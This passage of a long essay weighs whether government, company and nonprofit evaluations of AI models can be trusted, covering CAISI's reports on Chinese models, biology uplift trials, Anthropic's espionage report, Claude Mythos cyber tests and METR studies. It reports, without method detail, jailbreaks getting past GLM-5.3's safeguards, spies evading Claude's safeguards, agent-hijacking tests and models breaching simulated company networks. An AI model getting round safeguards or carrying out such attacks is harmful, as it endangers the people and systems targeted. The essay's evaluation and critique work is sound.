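His request for tests of early American models is weaker. It might be interesting to know how easily people could jailbreak GPT-3 in 2020, but nobody choosing a model in 2025 was considering GPT-3.

Hartford wrongly said that CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that CAISI compared DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller American model chosen to match its performance, and that CAISI explained this choice and acknowledged its limits. The press release still overgeneralized in saying that DeepSeek lagged behind "U.S. models" in cost, since that claim relied on a single American model.

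His criticism of the private benchmarks was stronger, since outsiders can't reproduce them. Keeping test questions private makes sense because public ones can end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well from memory. But a reader who already distrusts CAISI has no way to check that the secret questions are fair. CAISI could let a foreign institute or a university inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

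The strongest objection is that CAISI tested both DeepSeek and American models for Chinese government narratives but tested none of them for American government narratives. A model that repeated misleading claims from the US government could therefore have earned a perfect score. The comparison can be lopsided even if the finding about DeepSeek is accurate. A Brazilian newspaper choosing a model, for example, would want to know about both kinds of slant.

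### The objections about motive

Much of the evidence about motive is public. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST's press release called the subject "American vs. adversary AI". Hartford concluded that the report was a policy document meant to discourage people from adopting Chinese models. Given Lutnick's statement, that is a reasonable description of the Commerce Department's aim.

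It doesn't follow that CAISI's staff altered any results. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run the public benchmarks, so CAISI would risk exposure if it published a false score on those. Political pressure could more easily have affected which questions CAISI asked, which American models appeared in the headline figures, and how the press release described them. It could also have affected judgement without anyone noticing, as happened to the forensic psychologists who thought they were working for one side.

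So the complaint about motive is a good reason to ignore Commerce Secretary Lutnick's adjectives, but it does fairly little to justify ignoring the hijacking test. A business deciding whether to let a DeepSeek agent read its email should have taken that test seriously, whatever he hoped to achieve.

### Earlier suspicions and changes of name

Hartford thought the US institute was too close to people who sold AI, but earlier critics thought it might be too close to people who feared AI. The institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. That December, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST, worried about how the institute would choose outside groups for research grants and about the quality of the AI safety research it might fund. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, from unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected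 appointment of Paul Christiano because they feared his links with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The department appointed him anyway.

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. British ministers renamed their institute in February and said it would concentrate on security threats and crime, not free speech. Its earlier priorities had included AI's effects on society, such as whether models could manipulate people's beliefs. Critics including the Ada Lovelace Institute inferred that the government no longer cared much about biased or discriminatory AI. In June Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Critics inferred that the institute's job was now to help the industry.

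The American center, CAISI, has since changed its name again, to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed Trump's September 2026 order that the government say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

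The new name is weak evidence of bias, because the center still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as it did under its first name. Its published duties are stronger evidence because they openly favor one country, which few private evaluators would do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists testing American and "adversary" systems, resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

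### The later evaluations

CAISI went on to test several more Chinese models, and its reports became plainer.

| Model and date of report | CAISI's overall view | A result that favoured the model |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Behind in performance, cost, security and adoption | Downloads had risen nearly 1,000% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones | Beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test |
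| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than its American comparator on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Probably the best open-weight model at its release | No public hijacking attack succeeded |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the UK) | Well behind leading American models in cyber tests | Beat GLM-5.2 |

The report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did not quote a minister. CAISI said that the model was heavily censored in Chinese, where it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with only 7% in English, and that censorship in Spanish and Arabic was minimal. This breakdown by language is far more useful to a customer than a single multiple. CAISI was still grudging about the model's capabilities, calling it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks, although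 its own table showed a rise from 36.7% to 50.5% on one of the two cyber benchmarks and no change on the other.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro answered some of the earlier complaints. CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't drop the ones DeepSeek did well on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. V4 looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but only as good as an eight-month-old one on CAISI's tests. Two of CAISI's benchmarks were not public, though an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation, had written one of them.

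The cost comparison is the most persuasive evidence against bias. CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than V4 or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 still cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more. An agency that only wanted to promote American products would be unlikely to publish that result.

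CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared the developer's claims with CAISI's own results. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. For the mathematics questions, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt, which raised the scores by 5% to 10%. It also made a distinction that Hartford had wanted the year before, stating that it had run the model on its own servers and that Z.ai's hosted version might behave differently.

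### Did the plainer tone change the reception?

The best evidence comes from Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The text was dry and its limits were clear. The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. Lutnick again announced that America was in the lead, but in a separate post.

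News outlets framed the results in opposite ways. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported for Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of building cyberattacks, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Shen did not question the institutes' neutrality and presented their finding as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with K3 breaking through an entire simulated company network, which it did in one of ten attempts.

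The Hong Kong newspaper readily accepted the finding, because a weak result made K3 look less threatening. A Chinese newspaper that wanted to boast about K3 might have been more suspicious. On a programmers' forum, one user objected that K3 needs a lot of tokens and was probably still improving when it reached the test's limit. The UK institute has said that its methods probably underestimate open-weight models slightly. The two institutes can settle an objection like the forum user's by raising the limit and running the test again, but no further test could have satisfied Hartford about the government's motives.

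One forum comment and a newspaper story can't show that the tone made the difference. The institutes had also brought in a second country, and they were measuring cyber skills instead of political opinions.

Since then, Congress has also used evaluations in which Chinese models did well. In September 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited this finding when they warned that it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

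This makes it hard to say which findings go against CAISI's expected bias. If a Chinese model does badly, the Commerce Secretary can say that America dominates, and if it does well, China hawks can say that it is dangerous. A reader who suspects both motives can't tell from the model's performance which way to correct for bias. The cost of V4 Pro is one of the few results that seem inconvenient for everyone in Washington.

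### Whether governments are free of conflicts

The UK institute's claim to legitimacy is sound on funding, because a public institute's budget does not depend on a contract with a developer and its staff can publish a harsh finding without losing a client. But its other claim, about choosing which risks to examine, fits the record poorly. Trump directed CAISI in his plan to look for Chinese influence, and British ministers narrowed their institute's public purpose in the same year. Elected governments are entitled to set such priorities, but doing so gives critics a reason to ask what an evaluator was told to leave out.

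Government evaluators also depend on developers in some of the same ways METR does. CAISI describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in the US government and makes voluntary agreements with companies. The UK institute has described itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, and it relies on their cooperation to test models before release. Both therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with American companies. They can download DeepSeek's models and test them without its cooperation.

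Britain has less at stake than the United States in a contest between American and Chinese companies, so its findings on Chinese models should look somewhat more neutral, though it is also a close American ally. NIST's 2019 facial-recognition tests suggest that a government body can overcome suspicions of bias, since both the industry and its critics accepted the data. However, NIST did not present those tests as a contest between nations.

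### Testing by several countries

Joint testing is the obvious remedy, but who takes part matters a great deal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese model lags behind its rivals, and a 50% chance that the American evaluator would report a lag whether or not there is one. An honest evaluator reports a lag in 90% of cases where there is one and 10% where there isn't.

| Who reports that the model lags | Reader's belief that it does |
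|---|---|
| The American evaluator alone | 63% |
| The American evaluator and an ally that would share any bias | 64% |
| The American evaluator and one the reader fully trusts | 94% |

Adding an evaluator from an allied country does almost nothing to reassure readers who worry about bias, because they would expect both evaluators to be biased in the same way. It would help much more if they worried mostly about honest mistakes. The joint report on Kimi K3 would therefore have reassured people who wondered whether CAISI was competent, but would have done little for anyone in Beijing who thinks Britain follows the United States.

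Separate tests are better than a joint report because the evaluators can disagree in public. UK AISI has already measured GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own cyber tasks. In October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). UK AISI reports that an international network of government institutes, which met in Seoul in July, is working on common testing practices. China was not a founding member. An institute from a country that buys AI from both the US and China, such as Singapore, could add more credibility to a finding about DeepSeek than one from another American ally that has banned it.

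### Letting rivals review each other

Elon Musk has gone further and suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors are known to be biased against each other, so in theory even a suspicious reader should be impressed if DeepSeek found an American model safe, or if Anthropic found a Chinese one safe. But the same bias would make alarming findings, which matter most, easy to dismiss.

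American developers already review Chinese models uninvited. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks never worked on Anthropic's own protected models. This may well be true, but it is also what a competitor would like to report. Anthropic cited CAISI's assessment of the model alongside its own.

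Chinese developers can't test the leading American models as thoroughly in return, because those models are closed. They could test the public versions, but American companies are unlikely to give them access to the internal ones that worry METR. The House committees say that major Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Curi reports that some people think fierce competition makes Musk's idea unlikely.

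A more modest exchange might be possible, since the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that there was an opening for safety talks with Beijing. Each country could write tests for the other to run on its own models, and observers from a third country could check the results. No company would have to hand over a model. Each side would have to choose questions that it would accept from the other.

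## How published dangerous-capability results were received

Critics of CAISI's DeepSeek report had little doubt about which result the Commerce Department wanted. The motive is harder to guess when an American developer or a nonprofit publishes a dangerous-capability result, a finding on whether a model can carry out severe harm or give serious help with it. A company may call its model safe to protect its sales, or dangerous to advertise how powerful it is. Developers have been accused of both since 2024.

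### Two biology studies from January 2024

RAND, an American think tank, asked 15 teams of three people to plan a biological attack. Every team could use the internet, and some could also use a chatbot. *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with and without chatbots.

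Three months earlier, Politico had given readers a reason to expect an alarming result from RAND. Its article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to study AI and biosecurity risks. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the effective altruists' focus on catastrophe bordered on "fearmongering". RAND replied that it had strict rules to stop funders influencing its analysis.

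RAND's study was reassuring, which should have made it more convincing to anyone who suspected RAND of alarmism. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) compared it with OpenAI's study and criticized it without discussing RAND's donors. Walsh objected that RAND had tested only planning, yet had concluded that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of an attack. RAND also had not named the chatbots, so readers could not tell which models the result covered.

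OpenAI gave five written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. A randomly chosen half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) called this "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant.

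Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought OpenAI had used the wrong statistics. Researchers who run many tests often apply a correction, because a few results will look significant by chance. With ten tests, the standard correction cuts the threshold for significance from 5% to 0.5%. Marcus argued that OpenAI was asking one question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and so should have run one test without a correction. Walsh agreed that the results would have been significant without the correction.

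Some of Marcus's other arguments were weaker. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI had chosen as a sign of concern, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus called this a fourfold increase. But if GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about 17% of the time. Marcus also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins landing the same way up. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include better biologists could have led on every one.

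Some commentators discussed OpenAI's motives. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, quoted the technology site Gizmodo as saying that OpenAI was under pressure from policymakers and "would like to ease our concerns". Marcus guessed that the statistical mistake was accidental, but his main objection did not depend on whether it was, or on who ran the study. Walsh warned that any study a company funded itself would carry a perceived conflict of interest, but added that outside researchers may not get access to the unreleased versions of models that OpenAI could use.

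OpenAI acknowledged that its study measured only access to information. It then began working with Los Alamos National Laboratory to test whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work, which the study's written tasks could not show.

### Newer trials with novices

Developers have sometimes published unfavorable results from their own trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial in which Anthropic found no significant benefit from Claude 3, and a later one in which people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic would have had no reason to publish the later figures if it wanted only to protect its sales.

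In February 2026, two studies of novices seemed to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks and found no significant benefit from AI. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

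The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial, whose funders had different interests. They included the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, which might welcome a reassuring result, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics and might more readily believe an alarming one. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, but neither had authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who judged the novices' work did not know who had used AI. These precautions made it harder to adjust the result to suit a funder.

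The trial's main weakness was that few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks. For a reader who initially thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, the lack of a significant result should lower belief in the doubling only from 50% to about 40%, assuming a 5% false-positive rate. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the same calculation lowers belief in a tripling from 50% to about 22%. The novices with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps, which is another reason not to treat the result as proof that AI was useless.

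*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people before they saw the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Their median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed, about five times the true figure. They also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

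The change is modest, as one would expect from a trial with so few successes. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may have influenced some of them. But they were not ignoring the trial, since they said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

People still disagreed about why AI had not helped more. Some thought novices lacked practical skill that only laboratory experience provides, and others thought the models of mid-2025 were too weak. In November, researchers from SecureBio and RAND checked the novices' chat transcripts and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a task in which novices had to choose the right materials before assembling them. The original analysis implied that 56 of the novices with AI had chosen correctly and that only 12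 of those 56 (21%) had then succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41%.

Bad advice from the models therefore explained part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. Their argument rests on counts from notebooks that another team could check. This matters because SecureBio and RAND both work on biological threats, so a sceptic might expect them to look for reasons to worry. The finding also limits what the original trial can show about newer models, even if the trial was well run.

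One of those authors, writing for METR (2026), said the trial had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models during it. The author suggested running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release.

Companies can't easily wait for trials of that size. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much an early version of Beam and Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection used the trial to judge the added risk of releasing Beam, but acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody had tested the plans in a laboratory. These limitations make the trial weak support for a release decision, regardless of who ran it.

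RAND published a reassuring result in 2024, but in August 2026 it proposed nine ways to reduce a risk that Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarized as potentially catastrophic but manageable. The two positions are compatible, since the 2024 result concerned the chatbots of 2023. Together, they make it harder to say which result should surprise RAND's critics.

### Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage

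In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a sophisticated spying operation, which the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic said the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that the operation had needed little human involvement.

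CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that some specialists thought the report confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking, while others thought it gave a misleading picture of how spies work. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the attackers' techniques were "off-the-shelf" and that the report included no indicators of compromise.

When Anthropic reported a Chinese-backed cyber espionage campaign, it published no indicators of compromise, which are the traces an attack leaves behind, such as the intruders' tools or the addresses of their computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organizations use these indicators to find out whether the same group has attacked them. Without them, defenders could neither use the report to protect themselves nor confirm it. Government agencies had recently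 published detailed indicators for another Chinese spying campaign.

The missing evidence encouraged people to question Anthropic's motives. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", because it mostly showed how capable Anthropic's AI was and gave defenders nothing to use. The criticism of its value was fair, but the report also embarrassed Anthropic by showing that spies had got past the safeguards of a company known for safety. A reader could reasonably suspect Anthropic of wanting either to publish the report or to withhold it.

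The attribution to China was the hardest claim to check. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported that Yann LeCun of Meta was among those who disagreed with Anthropic. It also described someone giving Anthropic's report to Claude and asking whether it contained any proof that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Claude answered that it did not. This showed only that Anthropic had not published its evidence, since Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts and activity, which Claude had no access to.

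Beaumont's remark about off-the-shelf techniques could be true even if every detail in the report was accurate. If familiar tools can detect an AI-run attack, companies may not need new defences, but they might still need to respond faster, since an AI can try familiar techniques against many targets at once.

Later events made parts of the report more believable. Anthropic (2026) said in a September 2026 threat report that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it described, including a Russian espionage campaign. This will not have persuaded anyone who already distrusted Anthropic, because it came from the same company. The Hugging Face break-in was better evidence, because OpenAI, which disclosed it, had little to gain from supporting a rival's story. The incident showed that AI agents could break into a real company, but not who was behind the 2025 campaign.

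### Claude Mythos Preview

The suspicion that Anthropic used danger as marketing was already familiar when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and limited access to partners who could use it to secure important software. It backed this effort, Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits. Holding back a product costs a company sales, which makes its warning more credible, but it also attracts a lot of attention.

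The law firm Stephenson Harwood observed that governments wanted independent verification despite the disagreement over Anthropic's claims. The UK's AI Security Institute was well placed to provide it because it had early access to the model and had run the same kinds of test on other models since 2023. It could therefore measure the improvement without judging Anthropic's motives.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model continued an existing trend on single challenges but improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level challenges. It was also the first model to take over an entire simulated company network, completing the 32-step attack in three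 of ten attempts. The network had no security staff watching it and no active defences.

Journalists drew different conclusions from these results. The Decoder's headline emphasized what Mythos could do to a weakly defended network. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, emphasized that the institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one, and concluded that the question was still open. Digit's summary said that Mythos struggled more with complex chains of attack, the area where the institute had found the greatest improvement. Mythos had set a record there despite failing in seven of ten attempts.

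The test had no defenders, which mattered to anyone who had to act on the results. A bank, for example, has staff and software watching its network for intruders. Its managers could learn from the institute that attackers' tools had improved, but not whether the bank's defences would stop them.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported a stronger result from the institute's later testing, in which Mythos completed both of the institute's simulated networks. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend.

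Sceptics reasonably objected that GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos on several tests and had not caused a disaster when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that part of the disagreement came from confusion between versions of Mythos. Some tests had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger one. Other tests were too easy to show which model was better.

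Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measured how well a model exploits a known vulnerability. It estimated that the stronger version of Mythos was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics who had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos were right about that version, but better tests had since made their argument out of date.

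They had a stronger case about finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may not account for all of this increase, because Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased.

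Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test for Mythos because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer wrote that he saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than earlier tools had, but Mozilla judged it as good as elite security researchers. Both accounts could be accurate, since even a good tool will find little in code that others have already searched well.

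Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic's claims about Mythos weren't just hype, but accepted much of what sceptics had said about finding vulnerabilities. Outside testing helped most where it separated those two abilities. It could not have prompted Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, because the company announced that decision before the institute published its results. The clearest practical change was that Anthropic's partners searched their own software and fixed the vulnerabilities they found.

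### Longer tasks and slower programmers

METR has published results that please opposite sides of the argument about AI. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The blogger Philipp Dubach gives the figures as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. From 2023 the horizon doubled roughly every 128 days. People who expect AI to automate its own development soon can cite figures like these.

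In July 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some of their usual work with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Fortune reported that the result surprised both the programmers and the researchers.

Someone who had dismissed METR's time horizons as alarmism might have been tempted to embrace its slowdown result. That could be consistent, since a reassuring result is more convincing from a source suspected of alarmism, but calling METR's researchers incompetent in the first case and rigorous in the second would not be. The blogger Dubach accepted both results, treating the slowdown as valid for the tools and programmers METR had studied. This is only one example, and showing how METR's critics behaved in general would require comparing what the same people said about each result.

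The two results can be reconciled because they measure different things. The time horizon measures what a model can do alone on tidy tasks with clear answers. The trial measured how quickly people worked with early-2025 tools on messier projects they knew well. A model could complete an impressive task alone and still waste an expert's time by producing code that needs a lot of checking.

METR began a new trial in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools, but could not finish it as planned. METR (2026) explained in February that many programmers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to understate AI's benefits. METR thought programmers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier, but said its data were very weak evidence of the size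 of the increase.

Commentators misread METR's careful answer in two opposite ways. Moon (2026), in *METR's February 2026 Update*, wrote that programmers were "Still 19% Slower With AI", as if METR had confirmed the old figure. Other posts said the new trial had found an 18% speed-up, which was METR's estimate for only ten programmers who had returned from the first trial. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had called the new data too compromised to give a reliable result.

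The original finding also spread further than the correction. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls the slowdown being "all over the place", but its author had only just come across the update. None of these writers had accused METR of bias; a writer could trust METR completely and still repeat an outdated or mistaken version of its findings.

METR concluded from the trial that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, because the programmers mistakenly believed they had worked faster. METR later doubted Anthropic's staff survey partly because of research of this kind.

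### Comparing the cases

Suspicion about the source mattered most for the espionage report, which gave outsiders almost nothing else to judge. It mattered less for Mythos once the institute, Anthropic's partners and independent programmers had used the model. In the biology studies, critics could make their strongest objections without mentioning who had funded the work. These cases differ in too many ways to prove that checkable evidence made suspicion matter less, but in each case the argument became more precise when outsiders had something to examine.

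| Result | Suspected interest | What outsiders could examine | Who accepted it | What changed | What the reception mostly turned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RAND biology studies, 2024 | OpenAI: reassuring lawmakers. RAND: raising alarm | Methods and scores, but not OpenAI's full tasks or the names of RAND's chatbots | Some of the press; Marcus and Walsh challenged the conclusions | OpenAI moved on to laboratory tests | Method |
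| Active Site laboratory trial, 2026 | Funders from both industry and biosecurity | Registered plan and detailed results; SecureBio and RAND also studied transcripts | Many forecasters, cautiously | Forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2% | Method, then newer models |
| Anthropic's espionage report, 2025 | Marketing | No indicators of compromise | Some security specialists | Anthropic strengthened its own detection of misuse | Source and missing evidence |
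| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Marketing | Government tests, partners' reports and counts of vulnerabilities | Epoch AI on exploiting flaws; curl's maintainer was unconvinced about finding them | Partners searched for and fixed flaws | Outside tests and later evidence |
| METR's time horizons and programmer trial, 2025–26 | Raising alarm, though the trial pointed the other way | Published results and METR's account of why the second trial failed | Dubach accepted both; others repeated only the slowdown | METR redesigned its experiment | Method, and which result people had heard about |

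## When courts accept or reject an evaluator's findings

A court that doubts an evaluator's findings can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony, and the jury decides how far to believe the expert. The judge therefore mostly handles doubts about an evaluator's tests, leaving doubts about its funding and relationships mostly to the jury.

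### How judges screen experts

The federal rules on expert testimony took their modern form in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), in which two families blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for their sons' birth defects. The U.S. Supreme Court dropped an older requirement that scientists generally accept an expert's method, and told trial judges to check for themselves that the testimony was reliable and relevant. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the court asked judges to consider whether the technique can be tested or has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable.

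A capture-the-flag hacking test should do fairly well on these factors, since another team can rerun it on a released model and count the failures. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments inside AI companies has no known error rate. A judge could still admit it, because judges also admit opinions based on experience, but METR would have to explain how it got from the evidence to the conclusion.

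The expert's fee is not on the list. Judges usually leave it to the opposing lawyer, who can ask about it in front of the jury. Such questioning is better at exposing bias the witness knows about than the unconscious bias Murrie and colleagues found in hired experts.

The Supreme Court sent the Bendectin case back to the Ninth Circuit, which took some account of motive. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), the judges asked whether the experts had done their research for the lawsuit. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), the court viewed research done independently of a lawsuit as objective proof of good science. A scientist who reached a conclusion before anyone offered a fee can't have reached it for the fee. The families lost. None of their experts had studied whether Bendectin caused this kind of defect until lawyers hired them, and none had published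 their work on it in a scientific journal.

This ruling would often help AI evaluators, because they test models before anyone sues. But it concerns independence from the lawsuit, not from the developer. An evaluator could have close friends at Anthropic and still get full credit for finishing its report a year before the case began.

The 1995 court also held that the families had to show Bendectin more than doubled the risk of the defect. Suppose a drug raises the rate from 10 to 18 in every 10,000 births. It causes only 8 of the 18 cases, so any particular child's defect probably has another cause. An uplift study could have the same problem. If a model raised novices' success at a dangerous task from 10% to 18%, the result might be sound and alarming, but by the court's reasoning it would not show that a particular attacker had needed the model.

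### Research that Exxon paid for

In 2008 the Supreme Court set research aside because of who had funded it. Exxon was challenging $2.5 billion in punitive damages for the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, and one issue was whether juries set such awards unpredictably. *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case* (Mauro, 2008) reports that Justice David Souter's opinion mentioned a body of research on this question, including work by the law professor Cass Sunstein, but said "we decline to rely on it" because Exxon had paid for part of it.

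Souter did not identify any fault in the studies Exxon had funded, and he agreed with their general conclusion, but he relied on other sources when he called punitive awards unpredictable. The court cut the damages to about $500 million, which gave Exxon most of what it wanted.

The justices were choosing which background studies to rely on, not ruling on whether a jury could hear the research. They had no witness to question and held no hearing about method, so the source of funding was an easy test to apply. An AI evaluation could reach a court in the same way, for example in a brief defending a state's AI law. If a developer had paid for the evaluation, a judge might set it aside in a footnote without giving the evaluator a chance to answer, though the justices' footnote doesn't require any judge to do this.

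### Experts whom the judge appoints

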